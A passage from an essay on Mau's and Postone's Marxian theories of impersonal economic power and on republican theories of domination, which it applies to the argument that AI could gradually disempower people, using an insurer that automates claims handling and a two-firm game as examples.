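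The vertical relation includes many people who are not wage workers. Mau points out that taking land away from future factory workers is not enough. Their relatives must be propertyless too, because a young man can turn down factory work if his aunt has a farm and can take him in. Employers also rely on people who raise children, cook and clean without pay, and who often depend on someone else's wage. Marvin adds the case of a single mother in Britain who receives benefits but will probably still need a job to feed her family. In Spectre's interview *On the Economic Power of Capital* (2023), Mau says this is why he prefers "proletarian", meaning propertyless, to "worker". The vertical relation also includes people whom no employer wants, so it is more useful for thinking about AI than a theory that covers only people with jobs.

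Mau (2023), in *Mute Compulsion [Excerpt]*, calls the authority of the boss the "form of appearance" of an impersonal power, even though a boss is a person giving orders. He takes examples of this authority from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Walmart has banned casual remarks on duty as "time theft", and Tyson Foods has prevented poultry workers from using the bathroom. The sociologist Vivek Chibber treats such authority as personal domination of a nearly feudal kind, which employers add to the impersonal pressure of the market. Mau replies that managers have this authority only because they act for the owners of the workplace, and that competition limits how much freedom they can allow. He sees Google's free mindfulness classes as another way of getting profitable work out of people.

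Mau's account explains well why there are bosses, but it is less good at explaining why some of them ban bathroom breaks and others don't. Costco has for many years paid its warehouse store staff well above what Walmart's Sam's Club paid for similar work, even though the two chains compete for the same shoppers. Competition evidently leaves some employers room to choose how they treat their workers.

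### Horizontal relations: prices as commands

Firms compete with one another for sales, and workers compete for jobs. Following the historian Robert Brenner, Mau calls these relations horizontal. Postone's treadmill is the main example. Mau argues that the market passes on "compulsory commands", whereas economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek think of prices as a way of passing on information. When the price of a yard of cloth falls to 50p, the weaver with the old loom learns that cloth has become easier to make, but she can only buy the new loom, accept half the income or leave the trade.

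A firm may face this pressure even when no rival is better equipped. The Jacobin review *Under Capitalism, We're All Dominated by the Invisible Threads of the Market* (2023) notes that a firm has reason to cut costs simply because a competitor could do so first. The freight company in the AI argument might automate its dispatching because of a rumour that a competitor plans to.

Greed isn't the cause either. If greedy individuals were the problem, Mau says in the Spectre interview, moral education would be the solution.

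Everyone is subject to the market, but owners as a class gain from it. When workers compete for the same jobs, they find it harder to stand together, and employers can discipline them more easily and pay them less. Owners also compete, but Marx called them "hostile brothers" dividing the loot. In his theory, competition divides the total surplus value among them, so they share an interest in making it as large as possible.

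Mau treats the vertical and horizontal relations as distinct, though each affects how the other works. Market competition could not rule a whole society if most people could live off their own land, so it presupposes a propertyless class. This is his main difference from Postone, who treated class domination as secondary. But a propertyless class does not by itself require a market, since one owner of everything could assign people their jobs and rations.

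That possibility makes the Soviet Union easier to describe than it was in Postone's terms. Soviet workers depended on the state for their living, but the factories they worked in hardly competed with one another. In Mau's terms, this would be a strong vertical relation with a weak horizontal one, and there would be no need to look for a hidden Soviet market. It would also be domination by a known owner, the state, so it is not quite the impersonal power Mau set out to explain.

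### Real subsumption

Mau uses Marx's distinction between formal and real subsumption to describe how this power changes over time. Subsumption is formal when an owner takes control of work without changing how it is done. A merchant who supplies yarn to village weavers and pays them by the piece has power over them, but they still know how to make a whole cloth and could go back to making it for themselves. Subsumption becomes real when owners redesign the work in pursuit of profit, changing the machines, the division of tasks, the pace and the supervision.

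Once a firm has redesigned the work enough, workers can no longer do it outside the firm. Someone who has spent ten years fitting windscreens on an assembly line doesn't know how to build a car. Marx distinguished the objective conditions of labour (tools and materials) from its social conditions (the cooperation of many people). Under formal subsumption, the owner holds only the tools and materials, while under real subsumption the owner also controls the cooperation, without which a worker's skill is of little use.

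Something similar would happen to the freight company, though Mau does not make this comparison. In the first year of automation, it could still call its dispatchers back. After ten years, the dispatchers have retired, nobody has trained new ones, and the customers' software books loads in a format that no human reads. To return to human dispatching, the company would have to rebuild a way of working that no longer exists. Gradual disempowerment is more serious if many changes are like this, because people who later regretted them could not simply reverse them.

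Marx used the term only for labour. Following the ecologist Andreas Malm, Mau extends it to nature, and his clearest example is industrial farming. Over the twentieth century, artificial fertiliser, pesticides, growth hormones, antibiotics and hybrid seed turned farming into something close to a branch of industry. Hybrid seed, for example, made farms dependent on suppliers. Plants grown from the saved seed of a hybrid are uneven and yield less, so farmers who once replanted from their own harvest now buy new seed each year.

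The geographer Westgard Cruice (2023) thinks that Mau stretches the idea of real subsumption too far when he applies it to all the natural forces that industry uses. For Cruice, capital has really subsumed a process only if it has reshaped the process so that nothing else can set it going. Wind doesn't qualify, because it blows whether or not anyone profits from it, but broiler chickens do, because the industry that breeds them has shaped their bodies and life cycles. This narrower definition seems better because it keeps the term useful for asking whether a process could go on without the firms that now run it.

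Mau's other extension is to geography. Containers, ports, motorways and trucks let firms split up production and spread it around the world. Westgard Cruice lists three effects: firms can relocate to wherever labour is cheaper, firms and workers in distant places compete with each other, and the planet becomes something like a single factory. This makes the system harder to leave as well as harder to bargain within. If workers took over a plant that makes only wiring for car doors, it would be useless to them until the rest of the supply chain cooperated. Mau quotes the writer Jasper Bernes, who infers that any seizure of the means of production would have to be global from the start.

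Mau concludes from these cases that the power of capital is circular, because it is partly the result of its own exercise. Owners can redesign work because they already have power over workers, and the redesigned work gives them more. The same goes for farming and shipping. When a firm moves abroad, ports have a reason to expand, which makes the next firm's move cheaper and its threat to move more believable. Firms maintain this power in the course of ordinary business, so nobody has to set money aside for it, whereas a conqueror has to keep paying for a garrison.

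### Surplus population and crises

Two further mechanisms vary with the business cycle. When business expands, employers need more workers and wages rise. Higher wages reduce profits, so expansion slows, employers need fewer workers, and wages fall. Capitalism therefore keeps some people out of work, and Marx called them the relative surplus population. Mau accepts this argument but doubts Marx's claim that this population must grow in the long run.

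Unemployed people put pressure on everyone who has a job, because an employer who can easily replace workers can demand more from them. Marx retells a colonial writer's story about a Mr Peel, who took £50,000 worth of supplies and 3,000 working people from England to Western Australia. Land was so easy to get there that he soon had no servants left. Marx remarks that in such places, where the pressure of unemployment was missing, admirers of free markets stopped trusting supply and demand and called for force. Mau concludes that violent dispossession and unemployment both regulate the supply of labour, and that unemployment takes over once people have been dispossessed.

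Mau's account of crises answers the puzzle he started with. Marx and Engels expected economic crisis to bring revolution and were euphoric when a worldwide crisis began in 1857, but no revolution came. According to Mau, Marx then came to see crises as part of capital's power rather than a breakdown of it. In a crisis, weak firms fail and the survivors buy their machines cheaply. Overproducing industries shrink. Unemployment rises, wages fall, and workers find it riskier to resist changes to their jobs. These changes raise profits and prepare the next expansion.

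This is a plausible account of why economies recover, and it fits the years after 2008 reasonably well. But crises do not always weaken workers. During the Depression of the 1930s, American union membership more than doubled while unemployment was still very high, and Congress passed laws on collective bargaining, minimum wages and pensions that employers had long opposed. Capitalism survived that crisis too, but partly through concessions to workers, which Mau's mechanism would not lead us to expect. His argument shows at most that a crisis can strengthen employers.

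### What "impersonal" and "abstract" mean

Mau gives the word "impersonal" four senses.

1. The power belongs to a social logic and not to a person or group. A mill that changes hands has to make a profit under its new owner too.
2. The people under it are not bound to any one representative of that logic. A cashier who leaves one supermarket for another still needs a wage.
3. In some cases nobody can attribute its exercise to a particular person. When the world price of coffee falls, no one has lowered it.
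4. It acts on people's surroundings rather than on the people themselves. A landowner who fences off a common gives the villagers no orders, but they can no longer keep a cow.

He uses "abstract" in two senses.

1. People live under "real abstractions", quantities such as value that govern what they do although no one can see or touch them. A bakery with good ovens, skilled bakers and hungry neighbours closes because it is losing money.
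2. People find it hard to recognise this power as power, or to say when and where anyone used it. Mau contrasts a police raid with falling shipping costs and cheap fertiliser, which over many years can tie a whole region's farms to the world market.

The fence is impersonal in the fourth of these senses but not in the third, because the villagers know who put it up. The same is true of a manager who cuts a worker's hours, because the worker knows who sent the email. Mau says that the third sense applies only to some expressions of economic power. So the claim that nobody rules can be true in one sense and false in another, and anyone who makes it about AI should say which sense they mean.

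### Violence in the background

Mau says that the three forms of power come from different capacities but are thoroughly entangled in practice, and that capitalism needs all of them. When unemployment sets workers against each other, they become more receptive to racist ideas and racist violence. They are then less able to act together, which further strengthens employers. Similarly, buying and selling as formal equals every day makes it easy to believe that the market is a neutral device.

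Economic power also relies on the state, which enforces property rights and guarantees money. A tenant who loses her job and falls behind with the rent faces an economic problem at first, but if she stays in the flat she will eventually face a bailiff. Marx seems to suggest that economic power gradually replaces force as capitalism develops. Mau mentions this idea but says that establishing any such pattern would take extensive historical research. He is more confident that violence stays in reserve. It is very effective, but it is also visible and therefore risky, so those who benefit from the existing order prefer not to need it.

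Spectre's 2024 reviewer doubts that force has been so exceptional, writing that the compulsions Black and other racialised people have faced under capitalism "have been anything but mute". The American South after 1865 is a strong example. Freed people were legally free workers without property, as the theory requires, but several states passed vagrancy laws that let police arrest those without jobs and let courts hire them out. Mau concedes that it is far from clear what counts as exceptional. The distinction between economic compulsion and force still holds, because hunger and the threat of arrest are different reasons to go to work. But force has been much less exceptional for some people than Marx's "ordinary run of things" suggests.

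### How much an abstract model can explain

Mau describes what Marx called the "ideal average" of capitalism, meaning the features that every capitalist society must have. In the Spectre interview, he defends this approach by arguing that when critics attack one country's capitalism, defenders of capitalism can always answer that it is not the real or right kind. They can't give that answer when the criticism is of capitalism's core features. Mau accepts that no society is capitalist only "in general", and that political strategy has to start from particular cases.

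The Spectre reviewer replies that Mau provides no way of getting from the model to those cases, such as debt. Mau argues that propertyless people are always in a kind of debt, because they may live only on condition that they do some unpaid work for an owner. The reviewer objects that a theory this general can't distinguish an indentured Indian labourer in the nineteenth-century Caribbean from an American who defaults on a subprime mortgage. The reviewer makes a similar complaint about race. According to Westgard Cruice, Mau holds that nobody has convincingly shown racism to be part of capitalism's core. Yet Mau also says that turning workers' differences into hostility is essential to the logic of capital, which the reviewer finds hard to square with how little Mau writes about race in the book. The two claims are compatible, since employers could gain from dividing workers along lines other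 than race, but they don't explain why workers are divided along the lines they are.

A more practical difficulty is that the model can establish that a pressure exists but not how strong it is. An insured worker in Denmark who loses a job can usually draw benefits for up to two years, while one in Florida gets about three months. Both are propertyless in Mau's sense, but the Dane can be much choosier about the next job. The strength of the pressure is much of what we want to know about gradual disempowerment, because it determines whether a government could realistically resist it.

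The Jacobin reviewer complains that the book never defines power and avoids saying whether it is a capacity or the use of one. The difference matters because power often works without anyone using it. Someone who knows that you keep a gun in your desk, and that the law would not punish you for using it, will do as you politely ask. The 2021 article does define power, as an ability, which partly answers the complaint. But the reviewer also objects that Mau treats economic power as always involving domination. On this view, power over people need not dominate them if it responds to their needs and interests. A socialist government would also shape people's surroundings by building homes and railways, and Mau gives readers no way to tell its power from capital's.

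This objection matters for the AI argument because "responsive" is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by "aligned". Today's economy responds to people's needs to some extent, though they have little control over it. If responsiveness is enough to rule out domination, then people lose something valuable as implicit alignment weakens, but they are not dominated until it is gone. If domination is power that people do not control, as in Postone, they are already dominated, and AI would only remove some of the benefits that come with it.

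Critics also object that Mau says too little about how people act. *Domination and Agency in Capitalism* (2023) welcomes his analysis of capital's anonymous constraints but argues that a purely structural view of power is one-sided and needs a complementary account of agency. The Spectre reviewer says that Mau treats the proletariat as something that others act upon, and that he has no account of class struggle to match his account of compulsion. Jedlička made much the same objection to the AI scenarios. Mau writes that capital can never free itself from the human activity that sustains it, but most of his mechanisms explain how workers become weaker. Logistics, which he treats as a weapon against workers, has sometimes made them stronger. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days and won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. The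 contract they ratified the following February also restricts automation in the ports.

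## Whether power needs someone who holds it

Postone and Mau both describe a power that nobody holds, which many theorists would call a contradiction. In his dissertation, Mau quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, for whom power "presupposes human agency", and the sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the chance that one or more people have to realise their own will even when others resist. In Weber's sense, a general has power over soldiers and a creditor has power over a debtor, but a falling price can't have power over anyone because it has no will.

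### Power as something an agent has

Mau thinks that definitions like Weber's miss most economic power. They usually describe two parties, A and B, and an occasion when A does something to B. But A may have power only because of what other people do. The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, whom Vrousalis quotes in *The Capitalist Cage* (2020), noted that a teacher's low mark harms a student only because people outside the classroom act on it. Similarly, workers fear dismissal because they own too little to live without a job. Weber traced economic power to monopoly. By that standard, the only mill in a valley has power over its workers and twenty competing mills have none, although the workers may notice little difference.

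The most influential modern account of domination also requires an agent. It comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose neo-republicanism takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome. In his definition, quoted in Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), someone dominates another person to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The dominator need not actually interfere. A slave whose owner never gives an order is still a slave, because the owner could start tomorrow and the slave can only hope that this doesn't happen.

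Dominators must also be able to act otherwise. *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper that defends Pettit's approach, gives the example of someone forced at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. The guard does not dominate the prisoner, because the kidnapper controls them both. Frank Lovett, a fellow republican, makes the general point that "to be dominated is to have a master" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, 2018).

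Republicans have a good reason for this strictness. The students in any lecture hall could drive the professor off campus if they all decided to. If that possibility were enough for domination, everybody would be dominated by nearly everybody else, and it would make no sense to call domination an injustice. Philosophers call this the problem of cheap domination. Lovett's solution is to count only groups that have already worked out how to act together, or are about to. A homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet faces such a group, because the diners and staff can expect one another's support in throwing him out. A market is more like the lecture hall, because its customers could ruin a shop by all staying away on the same day but have no understanding that they will.

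### Capital as a Subject

Postone and the philosopher Chris Arthur still hold that power belongs to a subject, but they say this subject is capital. In his 1993 book, which Lichtenstein quotes in *Adorno, Marx, and abstract domination*, Postone describes the domination of people by "abstract, quasi-independent structures of social relations". He also argues that capital behaves like the subject in Hegel's philosophy.

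For Hegel, a subject stays itself by changing. It becomes something different and then recovers itself, as people do when they put an idea into a piece of work and recognise themselves in the result. Capital follows a similar pattern. A mill owner's £1,000 becomes cotton and wages, then cloth, then £1,100. The value persists through these changes and ends as money again, ready to repeat the process. It makes no difference whether the product is cloth, guns or books. Postone calls this Subject blind because its movement refers back to itself but it has no consciousness. Arthur does credit it with consciousness, that of the capitalists who act on its behalf.

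Marx called capital an "automatic subject", but readers disagree about whether he meant it. According to Mau and several scholars he cites, Marx was describing an illusion. He uses this and similar phrases when discussing how capital looks to people who see only buying and selling, or only interest. Money in a savings account seems to grow by itself, and Marx compared this to a pear tree bearing pears. Someone's work pays the interest, but the saver doesn't see it. Marx also cut the word "subject" from the relevant chapter of the French edition of *Capital*. This is fairly strong evidence about Marx's intentions, though Mau accepts that Marx could have been wrong to reject the idea.

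Alex Callinicos, a British Marxist, makes a simpler criticism. Postone admits that capital consists of relations among people in objectified form, so Callinicos concludes that Postone merely uses "subject" to mean "structure". If Callinicos is right, Postone could drop the word "subject" and lose very little.

Some critics think the word does harm. Jackson, in *Lebowitz, Lukács and Postone*, objects that Postone leaves workers' struggles no role except helping to reproduce capital. Yet Marx's chapter on the working day shows how the workers' movement and the factory inspectors together won legal limits on factory hours. Postone's answer to this kind of objection was that an approach that insists on human agency, and in doing so obscures the direction in which capital moves, is itself "profoundly disempowering". That is a fair reply to someone who denies that capital constrains what people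 can do, but the factory workers did not need to deny this to win shorter hours.

### Capital as an emergent property

Mau also has two objections of his own to calling capital a subject in Hegel's sense. First, Hegel's subject can give up anything, even its own life. A mill owner, for example, can give the mill to the workers and join a monastery. Capital cannot give up the pursuit of more value, because value that nobody is trying to increase is no longer capital. Second, capital cannot exist apart from what people do. Marx observed that goods cannot take themselves to market, so people must work, buy and sell in every cycle. Postone could accept both points, since he called capital blind and traced it to human labour. Mau says the disagreement is partly about emphasis and terminology.

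Mau's alternative is to call capital an emergent property of relations among people. He takes the definition from the ecologist Andreas Malm, for whom an emergent property results from how the parts of a system are organised, cannot be reduced to those parts and has effects of its own. Mau then widens the word "power" to cover both relations among people and the emergent properties of those relations. He deliberately extends it no further. The French sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an agent, which would include a landslide, and Mau objects that this erases the distinction between society and nature.

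This lets us speak of the power of capital without attributing a mind to it. But many things are emergent. A traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and it delays drivers who can do nothing about it, yet few people would say that it rules them. Mau says that capital's power always involves domination because it rests on separating people from what they need to live. The resulting dependence, much more than emergence, makes capital different from a traffic jam.

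### Structures and masters

Republican theorists also disagree about whether domination needs a master. William Clare Roberts, a political theorist at McGill University, argues in *Marx's Inferno* that Marx belonged to the republican tradition and extended its critique of domination from masters to markets. In *Dismantling Domination*, an interview with Polychroniou, he says that capitalists must act as they do or lose their place to more effective ones, and that everyone's livelihood depends on the unpredictable decisions of many other people. Spectre's *Marx's Republican Communism* quotes a similar account from Bruno Leipold's book *Citizen Marx*.

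The analogy with slavery is close. A slave deciding what to do has to consider what the owner wants. Marx's producers, on Roberts's reading, similarly have to consider what is most profitable, whatever they believe is worth making. A market, like a tyrant, is also closed to objections. A producer can contest a price by selling something cheaper, but that only strengthens the market's power over everyone else.

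Vrousalis replies that people who say structures dominate "confuse grounds with subjects". In one of his examples, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. In another, somebody has been pushing women, and only women, into pits, so men regularly get the chance to do this. The domination has become structural, but the man demanding the money is still the one who dominates. On this account, capitalists dominate workers, and the state and market norms make that possible. Vrousalis compares these supports to the roof of a cathedral, which keeps the walls up without being one of them.

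He therefore denies that pressure on the powerful makes them unfree as holders of power. Prison guards have to lock the cells, but that does not put them in the prisoners' position. This contradicts Postone and Roberts, who hold that the market rules capitalists too.

Vrousalis does agree with them that nobody needs to plan the result. He imagines a prison of 990 prisoners and 10 guards. Now and then a prisoner squeezes through a gap in the cells and becomes a guard, but there are few gaps, and guards remain about one per cent of the population over the prison's long existence. Each guard gains by keeping order, so the guards don't need to agree on anything. In another version, everyone elects a warden to improve life for guards and prisoners alike, and the proportion stays the same. The guards hold power without acting as a group, and elections and welfare can even make their power harder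 to see.

Dorothea Gädeke goes further towards impersonal domination. She argues that whether a mugger dominates his victim depends on the society. If the police and passers-by would stop him, his power depends on having a gun and an opportunity, and he does not dominate her. If the society tolerates attacks on women, he does, because his power over women will survive a change of circumstances. Gädeke then describes a woman in the sexist society who avoids relationships with men, works at a women's helpdesk and lives in a women's community. Pettit would say that this woman is only at risk of domination, because structures only "facilitate" it. Gädeke says that she is already under what she calls systemic domination, because she lives under norms that lower her standing and that she has no authority to shape.

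Gädeke denies that the system has any power beyond that of the people who keep it going. Hasan's *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) drops this restriction and argues that institutions themselves dominate, so that labour law dominates the worker. *Structural domination in the labor market* accepts that societies can produce domination unintentionally, but insists that an account of domination must include agency, because otherwise it may fail to explain how domination persists. That is a good argument about explanation, but it doesn't show that each case of domination has a dominator, since the people who keep an arrangement going may be suffering under it themselves.

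### A landslide, a sacking and a price fall

Three cases help to separate these views: a landslide ruins a village, an employer can sack people at whim, and the price of a product falls and a town's factory closes. Most entries in the table are inferred from the writers' definitions, because the writers did not discuss these exact cases.

| View | Landslide | Employer who can sack at whim | Price fall that closes the factory |
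|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit and Lovett | No domination | The employer dominates | Nobody dominates, if the owner had no real choice |
| Vrousalis | No domination | The employer dominates, with the state's support | Capitalists dominate workers before and after, but the price does not |
| Gädeke | No domination | The employer dominates because the law and norms allow it | Perhaps systemic domination of the workers |
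| Postone and Roberts | No domination | The employer dominates, under pressure from the market | The market dominates workers and owner alike |
| Mau | No domination | The employer exercises capital's power | Capital dominates both, though owners as a class gain |

The views agree about the landslide only if nobody controlled the slope. In 1966 a tip of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. Local officials had warned the National Coal Board, which owned the tip, about the danger to the school. The Board could decide where to put its waste, and the village could not overrule it. On Pettit's account, the Board dominated the village for as long as it had that power, and would have done so even if the tip had never moved.

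Employers are the easiest case for republicans. Roberts says that the power to sack at will is usually enough to secure obedience, particularly when workers have few other sources of income. The political theorist Michael Thompson argues that employers don't really dominate, because the logic of the economy determines what they do. *Up Close and Personal* answers that market pressure leaves employers free in everything that doesn't affect profit. A boss can harass staff or pressure them about politics and still stay competitive.

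Like the pay gap between Costco and Sam's Club, this is awkward for Mau. Capital explains why the threat of being fired is so frightening, but the employer acts on their own whim.

When a warehouse replaces supervisors with software that sets workloads and cuts the hours of anyone who falls short, workers are no longer subject to a supervisor's whim. The economist Yanis Varoufakis calls such systems "algo-bosses", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers them as a possible case of mastery without a master. Workers typically can't contest the software's decisions. But a company chose the software and can change it, so Pettit could still identify the company as the dominator.

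The price fall is the case that divides the two sides. Thompson's example is a factory owner who moves production abroad for cheaper labour. *Up Close and Personal* replies that the owner chose to go. Following the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, it counts a choice as voluntary if the chooser had an acceptable alternative, and a smaller profit is usually acceptable. That is convincing for a profitable factory. But if a pair of gloves costs £9 to make and its price drops from £10 to £7, the factory loses £2 on every pair. The owner can decide how much notice to give, but can't keep the factory open for long.

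It is hard to find another master behind the closure. The shoppers who bought cheaper gloves had never heard of the town, and the foreign manufacturers were only trying to sell gloves. The town's other employers gain, because they can now hire experienced people for less, but they did nothing to cause the closure. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Abizadeh quotes in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), argued that getting a desired outcome without intervening is no evidence of power. Republican theorists can still say that the closure exposes the workers to domination by whoever hires them next. But that makes the harm depend on a future employer, and some of these workers may never find another job.

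Roberts, Postone and Mau can say that the workers were already under a power they did not control. They then have to explain why this price fall is domination when many other unwelcome changes in society are not. Vrousalis supplies part of the explanation with an example borrowed from the political theorist Joseph Carens, an economy in which firms compete for profit and taxes then equalise incomes. If a boss in that economy tells a cook to use mushrooms instead of tomatoes, the cook learns that mushrooms are the better use of society's resources. In a capitalist kitchen, the same instruction carries the threat of being fired. The price of gloves might close a factory in Carens's economy too, but no one would lose their living. So a price has power over people largely because of what they stand to lose, which favours Mau's emphasis on propertylessness over Postone's emphasis on value.

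### What the AI argument needs

The boldest version of the gradual disempowerment argument is that everyone could lose influence, including the owners and officials who seem to be in charge. Gädeke's systemic domination cannot easily cover this, because she requires norms that empower some people while disempowering others. Vrousalis requires a dominating class. The argument therefore depends on the view of Postone, Roberts and Mau that a social arrangement can dominate all the people in it. Mau's account of this domination as an emergent property is enough, provided that something distinguishes it from other emergent effects, such as traffic jams. The argument doesn't need Postone's view of capital as a Subject. Critch also declined to call the process an agent when trying to explain how an economy could run out of human control.

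Postone's and Mau's theories together suggest two conditions for impersonal domination, though neither author presents them as a definition. The first is that people produce the arrangement by what they do and could organise things otherwise, as Postone says in answer to the comparison with a drought. The second, which Mau stresses, is that they depend on it for their living. The glove market meets both conditions, the landslide fails the first and the traffic jam fails the second. An automated economy would clearly meet the second but might not meet the first, because people might no longer do much of what keeps it going.

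If only agents can dominate, gradual disempowerment is domination only when somebody can interfere with people at will. That might be a few owners, a government or AI systems that count as agents, and the danger is then a new set of masters. If nobody has that power, people may still lose their influence and even their livelihoods, which would harm them without being domination.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people under domination typically have cause for indignation, whereas nobody can reasonably resent bad weather. Shelter and money help the victims of a flood, but someone under domination needs control over the power in question, and a generous allowance from the person who holds it would not be enough.

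This matters most for a comfortable future in which people live well and decide nothing. Republicans have perhaps the best explanation of what would be wrong with it. The people in it would resemble a slave with a kind owner, because their comfort would last only as long as something they could not control kept providing it. But republicans cannot use this explanation if nobody is in the owner's position. An economy cannot choose to stop providing for people, so on a strict reading of republicanism they would be lucky rather than dominated.

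In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit also accepts that domination matters only insofar as individual people are its victims. Anyone who warns that humanity will lose control would then have to show what particular people would lose, and many of them have little say over the economy today.

Republicans who accept all this can still oppose gradual disempowerment. *Up Close and Personal* argues that anyone who objects to personal domination already has reason to object to the arrangements that cause it, such as concentrated ownership. By the same reasoning, we should resist becoming dispensable because it would leave us at the mercy of whoever took power next. This argument applies to the government Duvenaud describes, which curbs the freedoms of citizens it no longer needs, but not to an economy that nobody steers and in which no such ruler ever appears.

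## What the theories add to the AI argument beyond ordinary economics

The AI argument has to explain how an economy that nobody steers can keep moving in one direction. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the preprint behind their conference paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give four reasons why firms would hand work and decisions to AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight will decide more slowly than their rivals. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power it runs on, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers have to follow rules on wages and safety and pay taxes on their staff, while few comparable rules apply to AI. And once people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and individuals stop learning it, an effect the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment.

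An economist would recognise all four reasons. The best case for using Postone and Mau is that they connect such reasons into one process. People who must sell to live change how they work to keep up with competitors, and the changes make them depend even more on the market. On this view, handing decisions to AI is another such change, and we should expect it to continue even if many of the people involved regret it.

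The theories also have historical evidence behind them, such as the collapse of English handloom weavers' pay in the early nineteenth century. If gradual disempowerment continues a process already two centuries old, people can check parts of the argument without waiting for more capable AI.

The published work closest to this comparison is probably *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It describes capital in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward. It concludes that AI systems are the best agents of capital that people have made, because they respond only to quantities, while people also respond to qualities. The claim about AI systems is doubtful now that they write and judge prose. The paper compares capital with a machine, whereas the table below compares two accounts of how people lose power. The table's pairings are inferences from the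 two literatures.

| In the AI argument | In Postone and Mau | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI because their rivals have | Horizontal relations among producers, including the treadmill | Close |
| People lose the skills they would need to take the work back | Real subsumption, in which owners redesign work until it depends on them | Fairly close, though people may stop learning a skill before anyone redesigns the work |
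| Changes in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse | Power that is partly the result of its own exercise | Loose, because Mau's circle runs mainly within the economy |

### An insurer that cannot go back

A hypothetical insurer sells car insurance for £600 a year, of which £60 pays for handling claims. Its assessors inspect damage, question the people involved and decide how much to pay. Most of its rivals then let AI decide their claims, which cuts their handling cost to £20 a policy, and the going price falls to £570. The insurer begins to lose customers who compare prices online.

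The insurer responds by giving its simplest claims to AI. Trainees used to learn on these claims, so it stops hiring them. Over the next few years it hands over harder claims too, and the experienced assessors retire or find other work. In the eighth year, after the software has wrongly refused many claims, the board wants human assessors again. It can't find any, because every insurer stopped training them at about the same time. New ones would need years of practice under experienced colleagues, who have gone. Even with a full staff, the insurer would have to spend £40 more per policy than its rivals.

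No single insurer can go back at a price its customers will pay, but all the insurers together could if they trained people for several years and charged more, or if the law required it.

Parts of this story have already begun. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that Chubb, a large international insurer, planned to automate 85 per cent of its major underwriting and claims processes, and that job cuts would affect about 8,600 of its 43,000 employees. Allianz announced in the same month that it would cut up to 1,800 jobs in travel insurance. A journalist in Insurance Times asked what would stop their competitors from doing the same.

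There are also signs that insurers are training fewer people. According to Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, employment in the American claims-adjusting industry fell by about 21 per cent in the year to May 2026, compared with 2.5 per cent for insurers and related businesses. Advertisements for junior adjusters have fallen by almost half since early 2024, while those for senior adjusters are still about 80 per cent above their 2017 level. We would expect this if insurers still needed experienced adjusters but had stopped training new ones. But hiring has slowed across the economy, and the article cautions that the figures do not prove AI is the cause. Nearly half of American insurers expect to add staff over the next year. Customers were more satisfied with how insurers handled property claims in 2026 than in 2025, and repairs took less time.

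An insurer might also automate only part of the work. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* relays a report that Allianz Partners cut claim processing time from days to minutes and kept people to oversee the process. This compromise can last only as long as some people know how to assess a claim, and they used to learn that by doing the junior work.

Losing a skill does not always mean losing power. *Who's in Charge?* does not count someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars as disempowered, because they do not need the lost skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Claims assessment is different because people also need that skill to check the software. Once nobody can judge a claim independently, a customer who thinks the insurer has wrongly refused one has no one to appeal to.

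Mau's four senses of "impersonal" do not fit this example equally well. The pressure does belong to a social logic, since a new chief executive would face the same rivals at £570. A mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders rather than shareholders, would face them too. If mutuals kept their assessors for much longer, we would know that shareholders caused much of the pressure.

The people in the example are not bound to any one firm either. An assessor can apply elsewhere and a customer can switch insurers, although both will find much the same software. But most countries require drivers to have insurance, so the state's power to fine drivers supports the market's power over them.

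The power can be traced only partly to particular people. Particular directors bought the software and approved the redundancies, but no one decided that the going price should be £570. Mau's remaining sense, that economic power works on people's surroundings, fits best. Nobody orders assessors to forget their trade or customers to stop arguing with a human being, but both happen because the trainee jobs and the person at the other end of the telephone disappear.

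### The same story as a two-firm game

Economists can describe this process without Marxian vocabulary. In a simple example, two insurers each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep human review or delegate claims to AI. The figures are invented profits in millions of pounds, with the first insurer's profit given first.

| | Second insurer keeps human review | Second insurer delegates |
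|---|---|---|
| First insurer keeps human review | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| First insurer delegates | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

If the second insurer keeps human review, the first earns 10 by doing the same and 14 by delegating, because its lower prices attract the other's customers. If the second insurer delegates, the first earns 2 by keeping human review and 6 by delegating. The first insurer therefore earns 4 more by delegating whatever the second does, and the same is true for the second. So both delegate and earn 6 each, though they would have earned 10 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep human review wouldn't help, because each insurer would still gain 4 by breaking it.

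Neither insurer is malicious or planned the result, and both would have preferred a different one. This example already contains much of what seems striking about Postone's treadmill.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how a game with payoffs like these could arise because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less on the products of every firm in the industry. Suppose a worker earns £100 a day and AI can do the job for £80. In one of the paper's illustrations, workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of the lost income. The firm then saves £20, while the industry loses £35 in sales. If there are two firms, each bears £17.50 of the loss, so the firm that replaced the worker comes out £2.50 ahead. If both firms replace a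 worker, each saves £20 but loses £35 in sales.

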